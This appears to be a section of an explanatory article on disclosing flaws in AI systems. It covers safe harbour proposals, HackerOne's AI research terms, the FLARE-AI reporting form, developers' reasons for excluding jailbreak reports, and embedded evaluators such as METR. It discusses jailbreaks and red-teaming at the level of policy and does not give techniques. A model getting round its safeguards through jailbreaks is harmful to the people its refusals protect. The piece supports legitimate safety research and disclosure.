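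Some of the same researchers took the idea to policymakers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening bans. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) set out how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. It called for safe harbour, standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programmes and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

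HackerOne turned part of the 2024 proposal into standard terms that clients can adopt. Under the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) announced in January, a company agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to sue. It also grants researchers limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if others take legal action. The announcement doesn't mention keeping accounts open, which was half of the proposal.

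New programmes on HackerOne get its older safe harbour for security research by default, but clients have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne explains in its guide for clients that opting in doesn't change a programme's scope. A company can therefore display the AI safe harbour badge and still refuse to pay for jailbreaks.

The terms also apply only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the airline rents its model from a developer, it can promise not to sue Ines for testing its chatbot, but it can't promise that the developer won't. She may have to read both companies' rules, and the airline may not say whose model it uses.

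HackerOne's guide advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. HackerOne lists Anthropic's closed disclosure programme as covered by the older safe harbour, yet the programme's policy gave Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over that question. Anthropic's current bounty policy uses the same words. In the closed programme, Anthropic said it would generally presume good faith in anyone who followed the rules, so most hackers had little to fear. But the protection matters most in a dispute, when Anthropic's sole discretion would conflict with HackerOne's advice.

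### Flaws that hackers keep to themselves

In HackerOne's 2023 survey, 46 percent of hackers said they had found at least one flaw and not reported it. Of those, 45 percent blamed the lack of a reporting channel. That is about 21 percent of all respondents, compared with 65 percent in Bugcrowd's 2026 survey.

The difference probably comes from how the two companies worded their questions and whom they asked, since reporting channels are very unlikely to have become three times harder to find in three years. Neither survey shows how many flaws went unreported, because a person who withheld one flaw counts the same as someone who withheld fifty. Neither company limited its question to AI.

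The problem may well be worse for AI. More than a third of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no channel for reporting flaws. Even where a channel exists, it may not suit someone worried about the consequences of reporting. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared let people report anonymously.

### One form for many companies

FLARE-AI, the open-source system that came out of that comparison, is meant to make reporting easier. If Ines found a jailbreak that worked on the airline's chatbot and on three developers' own products, she would complete one report in eight steps instead of filing separately with each company.

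A person reporting a flaw first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the reporting system stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. If a flaw has hurt nobody but a criminal could exploit it, the system treats it as a vulnerability and includes questions about possible attackers. It would skip those questions for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice by accident.

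Ines then identifies the affected products and describes the flaw and its effects. The form shows her the policies that apply to those products, so she can say which one the model broke. She can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are required. She then gets a file in a standard format that each recipient's software can read. She can download it and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients she chooses from a list of developers, government agencies and public databases. The system keeps no copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unrepaired flaws.

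The designers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hackers wanted a short form, while the companies that would receive the reports wanted more detail, so most fields are optional. Security researchers also tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. They complained about confusing terms and questions with no "unknown" option, so the designers changed the form.

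These sessions were a reasonable way to improve the form, but they don't show that FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or speeds up repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave that question for future research. They could test it by randomly assigning people who have found a flaw to FLARE-AI or to the existing forms, then comparing how many finish a report and how many affected companies fix the problem.

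A better form could also create more triage work. If Ines sends one untested claim to ten developers and each spends 45 minutes on it, they spend seven and a half hours in total. They would save time if they shared the checking. One of the people consulted warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises similar meanings as well as identical text.

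### Why developers limit testing

Piao and colleagues recorded the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned failures that testers could not reliably reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said the flaw could not be patched.

Google argues against jailbreak reports on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the attacker's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". The first reason is strong when a jailbreak produces an insult, but weak when it produces instructions that could help someone hurt other people. The second is a reason not to expect a complete fix, but OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks on biology, so they evidently think some jailbreaks are worth knowing about even though others will follow. Whether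 a jailbreak is worth reporting seems to depend on how much harm it could cause.

For less dangerous content, Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track problems through a separate channel and share data with researchers, but they do not ask companies to pay for reports. This approach would suit failures such as bias, where it may take thousands of replies to reveal a pattern.

Developers also worry that people could misuse a model and then call it research. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only those who followed the rules, and that anyone who claims its protection must be able to show afterwards that they did. Someone who sold a jailbreak to criminals could not show this. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, where a court has time to examine the evidence.

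A company deciding whether to ban an account has to act quickly, and it sees mostly the same prompts from researchers as from people misusing the model. Suppose it suspends 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to researchers, and everyone appeals. If its reviewers recognise 90 percent of the researchers and mistake 5 percent of the others for researchers, they will restore 90 researchers' accounts and 495 belonging to people who were misusing the model. If only one in ten of the others appeals, the 495 falls to about 50. Whether appeals are safe enough therefore depends largely on how many dishonest people use them.

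To avoid such guesswork, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would give its researchers access under its own keys and answer for any misuse. The developer would have less reviewing to do and fewer chances to favour researchers it likes. They cite the University of Michigan, which acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

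But this arrangement would help academics more than bug bounty hunters, many of whom hack part-time and have no institution to vouch for them. A bounty platform could vet them using their past reports, though newcomers have none. Platforms such as HackerOne would also profit from the vetting, and their clients include AI developers.

The hardest objection to answer is that reports take too much work to read, after a year in which several programmes closed or cut back under the load. But a safe harbour doesn't oblige a company to pay for anything or to answer every report. A company could promise not to sue or ban people who study hallucinations without agreeing to investigate every hallucination they report.

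### Evaluators on the inside

OpenAI and Anthropic have given a few outsiders much more access than any bounty hunter has. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with the company.

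Both companies had already worked with selected outsiders on narrower terms. CyberScoop describes a network of red teamers whom OpenAI vets and commissions for particular tests, some for as little as five to ten hours a year.

| | Open bounty | Private jailbreak programme | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Almost anyone | Hackers the company accepts | Staff of a few organisations |
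| What they can examine | Public products | Models and safeguards, with set questions | Internal information, within agreed limits |
| Who controls publication | Hacker and company agree on timing | The company | The evaluator, though the company can redact |

The main advantage of inside access is that evaluators can check claims that nobody could test through a chatbot, even a bounty hunter with unlimited time and complete legal protection. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

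Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about material they can't see. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for delays. These powers are weaker than Anthropic's control over its private jailbreak programme, where hackers need permission to publish anything about their findings.

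Six evaluators can't match a crowd's range of languages and expertise, however much they can see. METR also works inside both companies, so if its staff miss a kind of failure at one, they may well miss it at the other.
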